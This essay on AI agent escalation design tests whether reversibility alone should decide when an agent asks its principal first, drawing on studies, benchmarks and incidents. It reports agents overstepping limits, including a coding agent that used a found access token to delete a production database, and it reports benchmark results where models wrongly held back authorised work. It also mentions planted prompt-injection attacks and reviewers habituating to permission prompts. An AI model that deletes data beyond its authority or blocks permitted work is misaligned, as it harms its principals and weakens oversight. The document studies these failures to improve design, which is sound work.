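# Counterexamples to Reversibility as the Sole Test for When an AI Agent Should Ask First

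## The rule and the reasons for it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail, editing files, changing server settings or making payments. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Before each action, the agent can either go ahead or escalate, which means stopping to ask the principal for approval. Designers have to decide which actions the agent should escalate, and they often use the simple rule that it should ask before doing anything nobody can undo and go ahead with everything else.

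An agent that asks first only when an action is irreversible can get ordinary cases wrong. Suppose an agent that manages a calendar drafts a one-line reply confirming a meeting that its principal has already agreed to attend. Nobody can unsend the reply once the other party has read it, so the agent stops to ask, although the principal would have wanted it to send the reply. Another agent, which looks after a company's servers, plans to restart the payment service to load a new configuration. An engineer can roll the change back and fully restore the service, so the agent goes ahead without asking. Payments fail for 20 minutes, and the principal would have wanted to be asked first.

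The calendar agent asked when acting would have been better, which is over-escalation, and the server agent made the opposite error, under-escalation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) write in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent that fails to escalate when it is unsure spreads its mistakes at scale, while one that always escalates saves nobody any work. Over-escalation also does harm, because every question uses up some of the reviewer's attention and nudges that person towards approving without reading. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that safety peaks at some rate of escalation below "ask about everything", and that more questions past that peak make the system less safe.

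### Two claims in one rule

Stated exactly, the reversibility-only rule is: escalate an action if nobody can undo it, and otherwise act without asking. It combines two claims.

- Every irreversible action deserves a question.
- No reversible action deserves one.

A designer can accept either claim and reject the other. The meeting reply counts against only the first claim, and the restart counts against only the second.

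If the claims are meant to hold in every case, a single sound counterexample refutes either one. In a sound counterexample, either the action really is irreversible and the principal really is better off not being asked, or the action really is reversible and the principal really is better off being asked. Few designers mean the rule that strictly. Someone who offers it as a rule of thumb can accept both examples and keep the rule, since rules of thumb have exceptions. A counterexample then matters only if cases like it are common, or if the rare ones do serious harm.

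Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence of how common irreversible actions are. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface and had its own AI model, Claude, classify them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The researchers couldn't check the underlying data by hand because of privacy limits. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where saved versions make undoing easy, so an office assistant that mostly sends mail would probably have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

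Taken at face value, the figure helps the first claim. An agent that asked about every irreversible action would stop about once in 125 calls, so the waste would be small even if most of those questions were pointless. The figure does not help the second claim in the same way, because that claim covers the other 99.2% of calls. If one in a hundred of those calls deserved a question, the calls that did would outnumber all the irreversible actions.

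### Why the rule appeals

The main reason for the rule is that a reversible mistake leaves a second chance. A principal who finds a bad edit can restore the old version and let the agent try again, losing some time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, draws this lesson from a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live production database during a declared code freeze. The freeze did not prevent the deletion, but a snapshot held by the platform made it possible to recover the data. The paper concludes that "the boundary that mattered was reversibility".

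The same paper applies the idea to decisions that cannot wait for a person, such as cutting off a computer that is leaking data. An accountable person approves a class of actions in advance, and an action belongs to the class if it is "reversible on a timescale the organisation can tolerate". This is about as good a case for the rule as any in print, but the qualification about time already goes beyond the rule. Twenty minutes offline may be tolerable for a test server but not for a payment system, so somebody has to judge the harm done before the reversal. The paper also lists reversibility as one of five criteria, along with consequence, time pressure, how easily someone can verify the result, and exposure to attackers.

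Being able to undo mistakes matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because agents work in long chains of steps. If an agent makes a wrong assumption at step two, the later steps build on it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are still possible, so the damage extends to all the work that follows from it. When every step is reversible, the principal can go back to the point where things went wrong.

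A more practical attraction is that developers can often sort tools before the agent runs at all. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on what the tool does and what a rollback costs in practice, whoever authorises it. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a Microsoft research system in which a person and several agents share a web browser, shows how far advance sorting can go. Its developers label each type of action:

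- *Always irreversible*, such as uploading a file. The system asks the user.
- *Never irreversible*, such as scrolling a page. The system runs the action automatically.
- *Maybe irreversible*, such as clicking a button, where everything depends on the button. A separate language model judges whether the user needs to approve.

Only the middle group needs judgement at run time. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) similarly sorted 536 tools from 20 tool servers into five reversibility classes.

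*POLAR* (2026) describes a check that runs just before the agent acts. The program goes through the proposed tool calls from last to first and looks up an inverse for each one. Some inverses count only under stated conditions, which the program checks against a snapshot of the current state. It returns either a complete sequence of undo steps or the first call it reaches that has no admissible inverse, with the reason. This check also leaves little to opinion, because the tool labels and the snapshot determine the verdict, so an auditor with the same inputs should reach the same answer.

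The rule also spares the agent from having to estimate how much harm an action would do and whether the principal would mind. Both are hard to estimate, and language models have made estimates of this kind badly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest kept a hotel booking, and then let each model act on its prediction or escalate. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its own accuracy. The models also differed widely in how accurate their predictions had to be before they would act. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when its predictions were right only about 53% of the time, while the trend for Llama 3.3 70B implied that it would escalate more often than not even with perfect predictions. Neither a model's size nor its architecture explained the differences.

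None of those eight is a leading model today, and the same study found a remedy. After training on worked examples of weighing the two downsides, one small model made the right choice almost every time. However, this result depended on the prompt stating how accurate the prediction was likely to be. When the researchers removed that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Agents seldom have such a figure in real work, so the argument for a test that needs no estimate is still fairly strong.

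### The one-way door

Business writing has a popular image for the same idea, the one-way door. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, used it in his letter to shareholders for 2015. If you go through a one-way door and dislike what is on the other side, you cannot go back, so he argued that such decisions call for slow deliberation and wide consultation. Decisions that can be reversed are two-way doors, and in his view a small group or one person with good judgement should make them quickly.

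Bezos was worried about over-escalation. He wrote that large companies tend to use the heavy process for most decisions, which makes them slow, timid and less inventive. He discussed the opposite error in a footnote. Companies that habitually treat one-way doors lightly, he wrote, go extinct before they get large, so there are few to observe.

The original definition limits one-way doors to decisions that are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible". A trivial decision does not qualify even if nobody can take it back, so an agent following this definition would send a meeting confirmation without asking. Amazon's letter for the following year left out the size of the stakes. It described two-way doors simply as reversible decisions and added, "For those, so what if you're wrong?" Gupta (2017), writing in *Fortune*, also left out the stakes and divided decisions into reversible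 and irreversible ones. The door metaphor has since been cited as a precedent by *irredux*, an open-source gate for AI agents that prompts only for actions that restoring a snapshot cannot undo.

The rule also loses a safeguard when it is applied to agents instead of companies. Bezos left reversible decisions, which he called two-way doors, to people of high judgement, who could be expected to notice that a fully reversible restart would stop customers from paying. A gate that checks only a reversibility label would miss this.

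### Who uses reversibility alone

The rule is rarely used on its own, and the people who come closest to doing so add reservations. Waghmare and Sufi's default gate uses only an action's reversibility class to determine whether to ask. Yet they write that an action can do serious harm before anyone makes up for it, and that their classes do not replace limits based on severity or authorisation. *Magentic-UI* follows the rule for the two outer groups of actions, but the model that judges the middle group is told to require approval for anything irreversible *or* potentially harmful.

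Most published frameworks treat reversibility as one factor among several. Amazon Web Services' *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that an agent perform low-risk, reversible actions alone, notify an operator of medium-risk ones, and wait for approval of any that are high-risk or irreversible. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula under which the agent escalates if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage a wrong one would do.

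The AI companies' own guidance is similar. The sample instructions in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tell the model to consider "the reversibility and potential impact" of its actions, and to ask before taking any that are hard to reverse, destructive, or likely to affect shared systems. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, also combines several factors. An earlier OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives an "irreversible large financial transaction" as its example of a decision too important to delegate, which pairs permanence with size. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists flagging irreversible actions as one of several oversight tools, along with reviewing plans in advance and having agents report their uncertainty.

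Some designers reject the second claim. The documentation for Agno, a toolkit for building agents, uses a command that restarts a service as its example of an action that needs confirmation, and says that even reversible actions benefit from a check. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a security system in which a person must approve every change to the infrastructure, including isolating a computer or disabling an account, both of which an administrator can ordinarily reverse.

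How a framework combines its factors matters as much as which factors it includes. The table applies three rules to the two actions from the start of this section.

| Rule | Reply confirming a meeting | Restart of the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Ask if irreversible (the reversibility-only rule) | Ask | Act |
| Ask if irreversible *or* high-risk (AWS) | Ask | Ask |
| Deliberate if irreversible *and* consequential (Amazon's 2015 letter) | Act | Act |
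| What the principal wants | Act | Ask |

Adding a condition to the reversibility test with "or" can only make the agent ask more often, so it would ask before the restart but would still ask about the meeting reply. If the condition is added with "and", the agent can only ask less often, and it would send the reply and perform the restart without asking about either. A rule that handles both cases correctly has to use the size of the harm both to drop the question about a trivial irreversible action and to add one about a damaging reversible action.

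## What it takes for an action to be undone

The reversibility-only rule needs a list of actions that nobody can undo. Command names are a poor basis for that list, because the same command can be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another. In April 2026 a coding agent found an access token on a user's computer and used it to delete a customer's production database at Railway, a cloud hosting company. The agent used Railway's programming interface, where the deletion took effect at once, but a customer who made the same deletion from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway has since given the interface the same 48 hours. It also recovered the data, after first indicating to the customer that it could not, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire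 database* (2026). A label marking the command as irreversible would have been wrong for deletions from the dashboard, and within days it would have been wrong for the programming interface too.

Whether even a small edit can be undone can depend on how the agent made it. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes a feature that restores files to their state at an earlier point in an agent's session. The feature tracks only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools, so if the agent changes the same file with a shell command, rewinding does not undo that change.

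### Conditions for restoration

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for returning something exactly to its earlier state, which is called restoration here:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

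An audit log can meet the first condition but fail the second, since it may show an old value without giving anyone a way to restore it. A shared price list with a full version history meets the first two but fails the third once a customer has downloaded the wrong prices.

When restoration is impossible, compensation may still be possible, which means making up for the action with a further one, such as a refund, that leaves some difference behind. Residue is any harm that remains after everything possible has been restored or compensated. If an agent books the wrong flight, cancelling the ticket is compensation, and a cancellation fee that the airline keeps is residue. Some leftover differences are harmless. When Waghmare and Sufi created a self-numbering database table and then deleted it, an empty internal table stayed behind, which few principals would notice.

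Their five classes follow from these distinctions. The examples below come from Git, which programmers use to track versions of their files, and from SQLite, a small database program.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Viewing changes marked for the next Git commit | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Making a Git commit, which saves a version | 31 (5.8%) |
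| R2, compensable | A known further action at a bounded cost | Creating a database table | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Unmarking changes chosen for the next Git commit | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Running a query that overwrites database entries | 115 (21.5%) |

An action's most serious effect determines its class, and an unclassified tool counts as R4 unless a trusted description supports a lower class. Sending content to outsiders is also R4, even if the sender can later delete the message. Under the suggested policy, an agent may perform R0 and R1 actions without asking, but should report R1 actions afterwards. It should ask before any R2 action that falls outside a pre-approved budget and before every R3 action. It should never perform an R4 action on its own authority.

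R3 also includes any change to access, credentials or the availability of a service, even if the change is easy to reverse. Restarting the payment service would therefore probably be R3, and the agent would ask first. The classes handle this case correctly because the definition of R3 already includes some judgement about harm.

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are in R4 and only 15% are in R1. These shares aren't directly comparable to Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, because the registry lists each tool once, regardless of how often agents call it.

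The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Of the 31 tools labeled restorable in the registry, only one kept that label. Many of the disagreements were about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery, which depend on the deployment and can't be determined from a tool's name. Because Sufi was a co-author and saw the AI's suggestions, the match rate doesn't measure independent agreement or the registry's accuracy. But it suggests that developers will find it harder to sort tools in advance than the rule's supporters might hope.

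### Rollbacks that destroy other people's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether particular undo procedures worked. In the file tests, an agent edited a document, and in some runs a colleague then edited it too. The researchers compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

- *Restoring the saved copy* brought back the original text when nobody else had touched the file. When a colleague had edited it afterwards, this erased the colleague's work every time.
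- *Restoring only if the file was unchanged* protected the colleague's work by leaving the file alone, so the agent's mistake stayed in place.
- *Merging the versions* removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, the program left the matter for a person.

Similar failures appeared in Git and SQLite. Undoing an ordinary commit worked. But if a colleague had made a later commit, the same undo command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. If the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, undoing the commit restored the files, but Git lost its record of the unfinished merge. In SQLite, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added to it. The database then matched its original state exactly,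 so a check that only compared the states before and after would have passed.

Preparation could also make an irreversible action recoverable. The overwriting query is in R4 because the database finalises the change before the agent can cancel it. When the researchers saved the old values first, a second query restored them unless someone else had changed the entry in the meantime.

Reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Drafts in a richer editor were lost in all three browsers, while a page that saved every keystroke locally recovered its text in all three. These results show that an undo command is weak evidence that an action is reversible. They don't measure how often undoing fails in practice, because the researchers chose these small tests to probe particular claims.

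### How often such a gate would stop

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how many questions a gate would generate by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two sets of simulated office and customer-service tasks. They counted approval points, the calls at which a gate would have required approval. Their gate required it for classes R2 to R4, and it also treated outgoing data as a possible leak once the agent had read anything. They compared it with a simple gate that separated reading from writing and ignored reversibility.

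Across the 1,209 runs without an attack, the reversibility gate would have stopped 1,904 times and the simple gate 1,895 times. Sorting the writes by reversibility therefore did not reduce the number of questions overall. In the airline, retail and telecom tasks, the two gates stopped equally often in every run, apparently because hardly any of the writes counted as restorable. Automatic backups before eligible file edits would have removed only one of the 1,904 stops.

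The reversibility gate did better in runs where an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. The reversibility gate would have stopped all 29, while the simple gate would have stopped 18. The difference disappeared when the researchers treated visits to web pages as ordinary reading.

In this replay, the gate stopped at more than one call in five, compared with about one in 125 in Anthropic's figures. Part of the gap comes from the type of work, since customer-service agents constantly change bookings and orders. The rest depends on which actions the designer chooses to gate, because a gate that stops for compensable actions will stop far more often than one that stops only when no recovery is possible.

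### From yes or no to a degree

In classical planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, an action is reversible if some later sequence leads back to the initial state. This is a yes-or-no property. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, examined the effects of building this property into a learning agent. Their agent earned a reward for its task and lost some of it for disturbing its surroundings. The simplest penalty measures how hard it is to return to a chosen comparison state, called the baseline.

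If the shortest way back takes n steps, the penalty is 1 − γⁿ, where γ is a discount such as 0.99. At that discount, the penalty is about 0.10 for a change that takes ten steps to reverse, about 0.63 for one that takes a hundred, and 1 for one that nobody can reverse. If γ is exactly 1, the penalty is 0 for every change that can be reversed and 1 for every change that can't, which is the yes-or-no property again.

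With the discount, the penalty varies among reversible changes, but it is still exactly 1 for any irreversible change. The agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so after the first it has no reason to spare the others. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid where a box blocked the way to a goal. On the short route, the agent pushed the box into a corner, where it stuck permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushed it to a place where it could be moved again. Neither route allowed an exact return to the start, because the agent ended up on the other side of the box, so both carried the maximum penalty. The agent took the short route, just as it did with no penalty.

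The alternative, relative reachability, measures how much less reachable each possible state is from the current state than from the baseline, then averages the loss over all states. With this penalty, the agent took the longer route. For example, a shelf of three vases that nobody can mend has eight possible arrangements, since each vase is either intact or broken. All eight are reachable while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase rules out four of them, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three rules out seven, for a penalty of 0.875.

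The criticism of the plain penalty is therefore correct, and relative reachability partly answers it. But relative reachability counts lost possibilities, so destroying a family heirloom carries the same penalty as destroying a cheap vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight and learning the weights from human feedback. With these weights, the measure would no longer depend on reversibility alone, since the weights express how much people care about what is lost.

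The same experiments help explain the rollbacks that erased a colleague's work. In one grid, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. When relative reachability used the starting state as its baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been irreversible. It no longer did so when the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A good rollback likewise restores the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing, which includes the colleague's later edits.

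*Learning to Undo* (2025) later added an undo step to this line of work, returning a learning agent to its previous state when a move turns out much worse than expected. This reduced falls by more than 99.8% in a simulated grid with a cliff. A simulator can always restore the previous state, but an agent that sends mail or makes payments may be unable to undo those actions.

Reversibility can also describe a whole task. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) ask how well an agent can adapt when its user changes the instructions partway through. They sort actions into four classes: idempotent (reading a file), reversible (creating a file that the agent can delete), compensable (booking a ticket that it can cancel for a fee) and irreversible (settling a payment). A task's reversibility ratio is the share of its available tools in the first two classes, so a task with 15 such tools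 out of 20 scores 0.75. Once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions, no amount of planning can avoid some loss. The state to be restored excludes lost time, which is contentious when an action takes a service offline.

A language model graded the recovery method's results on simulated tasks from 1 to 5. At a ratio of 1, the method scored 0.19 points lower than an agent that had known about the change of instructions from the start. At the three lower ratios, it scored between 0.44 and 0.77 points lower. Among those three, the gap was widest at 0.75 and narrowest at 0.25, so it did not grow steadily as the ratio fell. One likely reason is that the ratio counts tools and ignores how often the agent uses them.

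*POLAR* scores the undo plan for a proposed action. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1, based on weights that a person sets in advance, and the plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. Among the plans that passed the check, those made up of exact inverses scored 1, and those that relied on compensation scored 0.855 or 0.81, depending on the loss involved. Using up a single-use certificate or emailing one scores 0. In the experiments, the program refused any action whose plan scored below 0.80, so the graded score was reduced to a yes-or-no decision.

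Scoring a plan by its weakest step brings back the problem of the hundred vases. A plan that compensates for one changed flight at 0.81 scores the same as a plan that compensates for fifty at 0.81 each. The program adds up the losses, but it uses the total only to choose among undo plans that have already passed.

*POLAR* improved task scores in eight of 18 combinations of six models and three kinds of customer service. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, scored from 0 to 1. In retail, one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and the program mostly blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have requested. A stripped-down version that refused nearly every change to an airline booking gained 0.087, against 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that grading reversibility worked better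 than simply refusing. Task scores also do not measure prevented harm, and the paper describes its own score as measuring recoverability, not safety or authorisation.

Sending a message is one of the most common things an agent does, and these systems classify it differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a recovery system for agents that operate ordinary apps, treats a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi put messages to outsiders in R4, and *POLAR* gives them 0. Each answer suits some messages. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but if a list of salaries goes to the wrong person, a correction can't make that person forget it. Anyone who adopts the reversibility-only rule therefore has to decide whether compensation counts as undoing. The agent will send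 both messages without asking if it counts, and will ask about both if it doesn't.

### Time limits on undoing

Many actions are reversible only for a while. By default, a Gmail sender has five seconds to cancel an email, and can extend this to 30 seconds (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). After that, the sender cannot recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

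Google keeps a deleted Drive file in the bin for 30 days and then deletes it permanently, unless the user empties the bin sooner. For 25 days after the permanent deletion, Google may still be able to recover the file if its owner asks. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion of a private file is restorable at first, becomes hard to recover from when only Google can bring the file back, and ends up irreversible, although the agent did nothing further. Putting a shared file in the bin does not stop other people from opening it, so an agent cannot stop a leak by binning the document.

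An undo window helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the window closes. Five seconds may be enough for a person who has pressed "Send" and is still looking at the screen, but it is useless to a principal whose agent sends mail overnight. Even Railway's 48 hours can be too short. If an agent deletes a project at six on a Friday evening, the deletion becomes final at six on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. In the Railway support thread *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, an employee tells a customer who had missed the deadline that the company has no copy left to restore.

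Designers can also add an undo window to actions that lack one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Cordon that holds an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing them. If an outbox held mail for an hour, the agent could send the meeting confirmation without asking first and the principal would have an hour to withdraw it, but every message would arrive an hour late.

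## Irreversible actions that are not worth a question

Many irreversible actions are not worth a question, even if holding mail in an outbox makes it easier to live with a rule that requires one every time.

An agent can't take back a reply confirming a meeting. If it gets the time wrong, somebody has to send a correction, and at worst one person turns up at the wrong hour. Asking first would add almost nothing, because the principal has already agreed to attend. Reading and approving the draft would also take the principal about as long as writing the reply.

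A cache holds copies that a program keeps so that it doesn't have to download or compute the same things again. If an agent permanently deletes a cache to free disk space, the program builds a new one the next time it runs, so a mistake only makes the program start slowly. If asked, the principal might not recognise the folder's name and would then have to rely on the agent's explanation of what it holds.

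When a deleted cache rebuilds itself, the new files can differ from the old ones, for instance because the program downloads a newer version of something. To call the deletion reversible anyway, a designer has to decide that the difference doesn't matter, which is a judgement about harm.

The rule requires an agent to ask before it writes to a log that can't be edited. Many companies keep such logs, which programs can only add to, so that no one can hide what happened. When an agent records that it has filed an invoice, the entry is permanent, and if it is wrong, the agent adds a correction below it. If the agent also logs its questions, it can never finish, because it must ask before logging each question, which creates another question to log.

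People already let agents take some of these actions alone. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, Claude rated groups of calls for risk, from 1 (no consequences) to 10 (substantial harm). Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 out of 10 for independence from human instructions.

Pochampally (2026) argues in *DelegationBench*, a test of when models ask first, that a good agent should notice the difference between moving a generated thumbnail to the bin and deleting it permanently. It should, but it can often use the bin instead of asking. That doesn't help when the aim is to free disk space, since files in the bin still take up room.

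### What unnecessary questions cost

The most obvious drawback of asking is delay. A principal may need only seconds to approve a reply, but the agent can wait hours for that approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of them. An automated reviewer approved 713 of those, though some approvals may have been mistakes, since the reviewer missed about one in ten overeager actions in a separate test.

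Frequent questions also lead people to approve without reading, which psychologists call habituation. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone are weak evidence of habituation, because most of the commands were probably safe to approve.

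A controlled experiment in the 2026 article is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

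The testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing the prompts with the automated check. Tiredness may explain some of the decline. Habituation during the session can't explain why more than four in five testers approved the command even early on. Some may have already had the habit, and others may not have understood what they were reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and in 31 of them the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files.

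*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that users had switched off approval in 80 of the same 290 reports, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. Unnecessary questions can therefore lead a principal to turn off necessary ones. Someone who disables prompts to avoid being asked about meeting replies may also disable the prompt before a large payment.

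A defender of the rule can fairly object that these figures come from systems that ask about far more than irreversible actions. If a coding agent stopped only once in 125 calls, its user might read every question. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of permission requests, so people push back on some kinds of question, although they may have rejected many plans just to improve them. But an agent that mostly handles mail would still ask often. If it sends 50 replies a day, the rule makes it ask 50 questions, and the question about the one reply that needs care is mixed in with 49 about routine replies.

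### Agents that hold back authorised work

Several recent tests measure how often models hold back work that they have permission to do. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gave models 106 descriptions of an agent about to act, each with the request, the proposed action and the available evidence. The model had to proceed or hold, and asking for approval counted as holding. Across 30 combinations of model and setting, the models wrongly held authorised work on 28.1% of opportunities and allowed unsafe work on 1.0%.

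In one case, based on a real scandal, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 combinations held. In its counterpart, an agent is about to send one notice for a confirmed overpayment, and signed checks cover the legal basis, the person's eligibility and due process. Twenty-four of the 30 still held. A debt notice matters far more than a meeting reply, but a question is equally unnecessary if the answer is already in the evidence.

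The prompt may have caused some of this caution. It told models to ask when an action was materially risky, and listed grounds including "external", "costly" and "low-reversibility outside the workspace", joined by "or". Every debt notice is external, so a model that read the list literally would hold even the authorised one. Serdar and Mertayak did not test other wordings or match the two kinds of case for difficulty. Leaving out 17 cases with a possibly misleading risk flag reduced the rate of wrongly held work to 19.4%.

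Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, had agents carry out tasks with simulated tools. They built matched versions of each task, including one that looked risky but was authorised and one that looked routine but was not. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the routine-looking unauthorised actions but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking authorised tasks. When the researchers added a small trained model that revised the agent's reasoning just before each action, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the authorised tasks and still blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions, but its safety score across all task types fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. The higher completion rate shows that lack of ability can't explain all the original failures, though some of the tasks may have been too hard.

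*SudoBench* (2026) found a similar pattern. Four models refused 98–100% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33–61% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of the authorised requests but refused only 32% of the unauthorised ones.

These tests measure general caution rather than the effect of a reversibility rule, and a refusal is worse for the principal than a question. They may also overstate how often working agents stop. Pochampally compared ten models' judgements about a proposed action with their behaviour when they did the same task with tools. Every model asked less often when acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, asked in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of its tool-using runs. Even in their judgements, the models erred in both directions, failing to act in 19–29% of the trials where at least two of three human annotators would have acted, and acting in 20–59%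 of those where at least two would not. Many of these trials left it unclear what the user had authorised, unlike Serdar and Mertayak's cases.

The same study suggests that models can tell some trivial irreversible actions from serious ones. Four scenarios paired two wordings, "permanently delete" and "remove", with two targets, a disposable cache file and a thesis. On average, the models' rate of acting was 28 percentage points lower for the thesis than for the cache file, while the wording changed it by only two points.

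### When a reply stops being routine

The meeting reply is a sound counterexample only while it stays routine. Suppose the principal works for a removals firm, and a customer wants to meet about moving offices. The agent's reply can change a little at a time:

| Reply | What could go wrong | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|
| "Thursday at three works to discuss your office move." | Someone has to correct the time | No |
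| The same, plus "Sorry we damaged your desks last time. That was our fault." | The customer uses the admission in a claim | Yes |
| The same as the first, plus "We'll do the packing for free." | The firm has to honour the offer or anger the customer | Yes |
| The same as the first, plus "I have to leave by four for a hospital appointment." | The customer learns about the principal's health | Yes |
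| The first reply, sent to the customer's landlord by mistake | The landlord learns that the tenant plans to leave | Yes |

All five are irreversible once somebody has read them, so the reversibility-only rule treats them alike. The principal wants to be asked about four of them because of the harm they could do and because the answer might be no. If the principal had told the agent to offer free packing, the third reply would need no question either. The topic alone isn't enough to decide whether to ask, since "Sorry for the slow reply" also admits a fault and hardly anyone would want to approve it.

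An unauthorised promise can do real harm. In one of Serdar and Mertayak's cases, Air Canada had to stand by what its chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares. The last row of the table has a parallel in software. Anthropic points out that sending the same code to a shared repository can be routine or a leak, depending on who can see it, so its automated check covers the destination as well as the command.

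An agent that sends routine replies without asking has to notice when a reply isn't routine, and there is only weak evidence that models can do this with email. In Pochampally's four email scenarios, a more consequential context lowered the rate of acting by an average of only one percentage point, compared with 94 points for a code change. The main action that Serdar and Mertayak's models allowed when they should have held it was a calendar invitation. This evidence is too limited to settle the matter, but it gives the rule's defender a reasonable argument that an agent that can't tell which replies are risky may be safer asking about all of them.

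That argument relies on the principal catching what the agent misses. In Anthropic's experiment, people who had already seen 50 prompts refused only about one dangerous command in 20. A principal would probably do better with emails, which are easier to understand than shell commands, but one who has approved 49 confirmations that day could easily miss the offer of free packing in the fiftieth.

### Delayed sending and standing permission

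A defender of the rule can try to avoid the pointless questions by, for example, holding every reply in an outbox for ten minutes so that it counts as reversible.

The delay removes the question about the routine reply, but it also makes the reply with the admission of fault reversible for the same ten minutes, so the agent sends that harmful reply without asking too. The principal could check the outbox every ten minutes, but that would take at least as much attention as the questions did. A better design would send routine replies after a short delay and hold the others until the principal has read them. To sort them, the agent would have to consider how much harm each reply could do, because every message in the outbox is equally easy to cancel.

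A principal can give an agent standing permission to confirm any meeting the principal has already agreed to, so the agent stops asking about those. Taken literally, a rule to ask before every irreversible action doesn't allow this, because each reply is still irreversible. The rule can sensibly be read to count standing permission as approval given in advance. But the principal still has to choose which irreversible actions to approve that way, and reversibility doesn't help them choose between confirming a meeting and admitting fault, since neither can be undone. They have to consider how much harm each could do and whether they would ever refuse it.

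People often make these permissions too broad. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Nearly all of them had at least one rule that in practice allowed almost any command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies written by users blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it.

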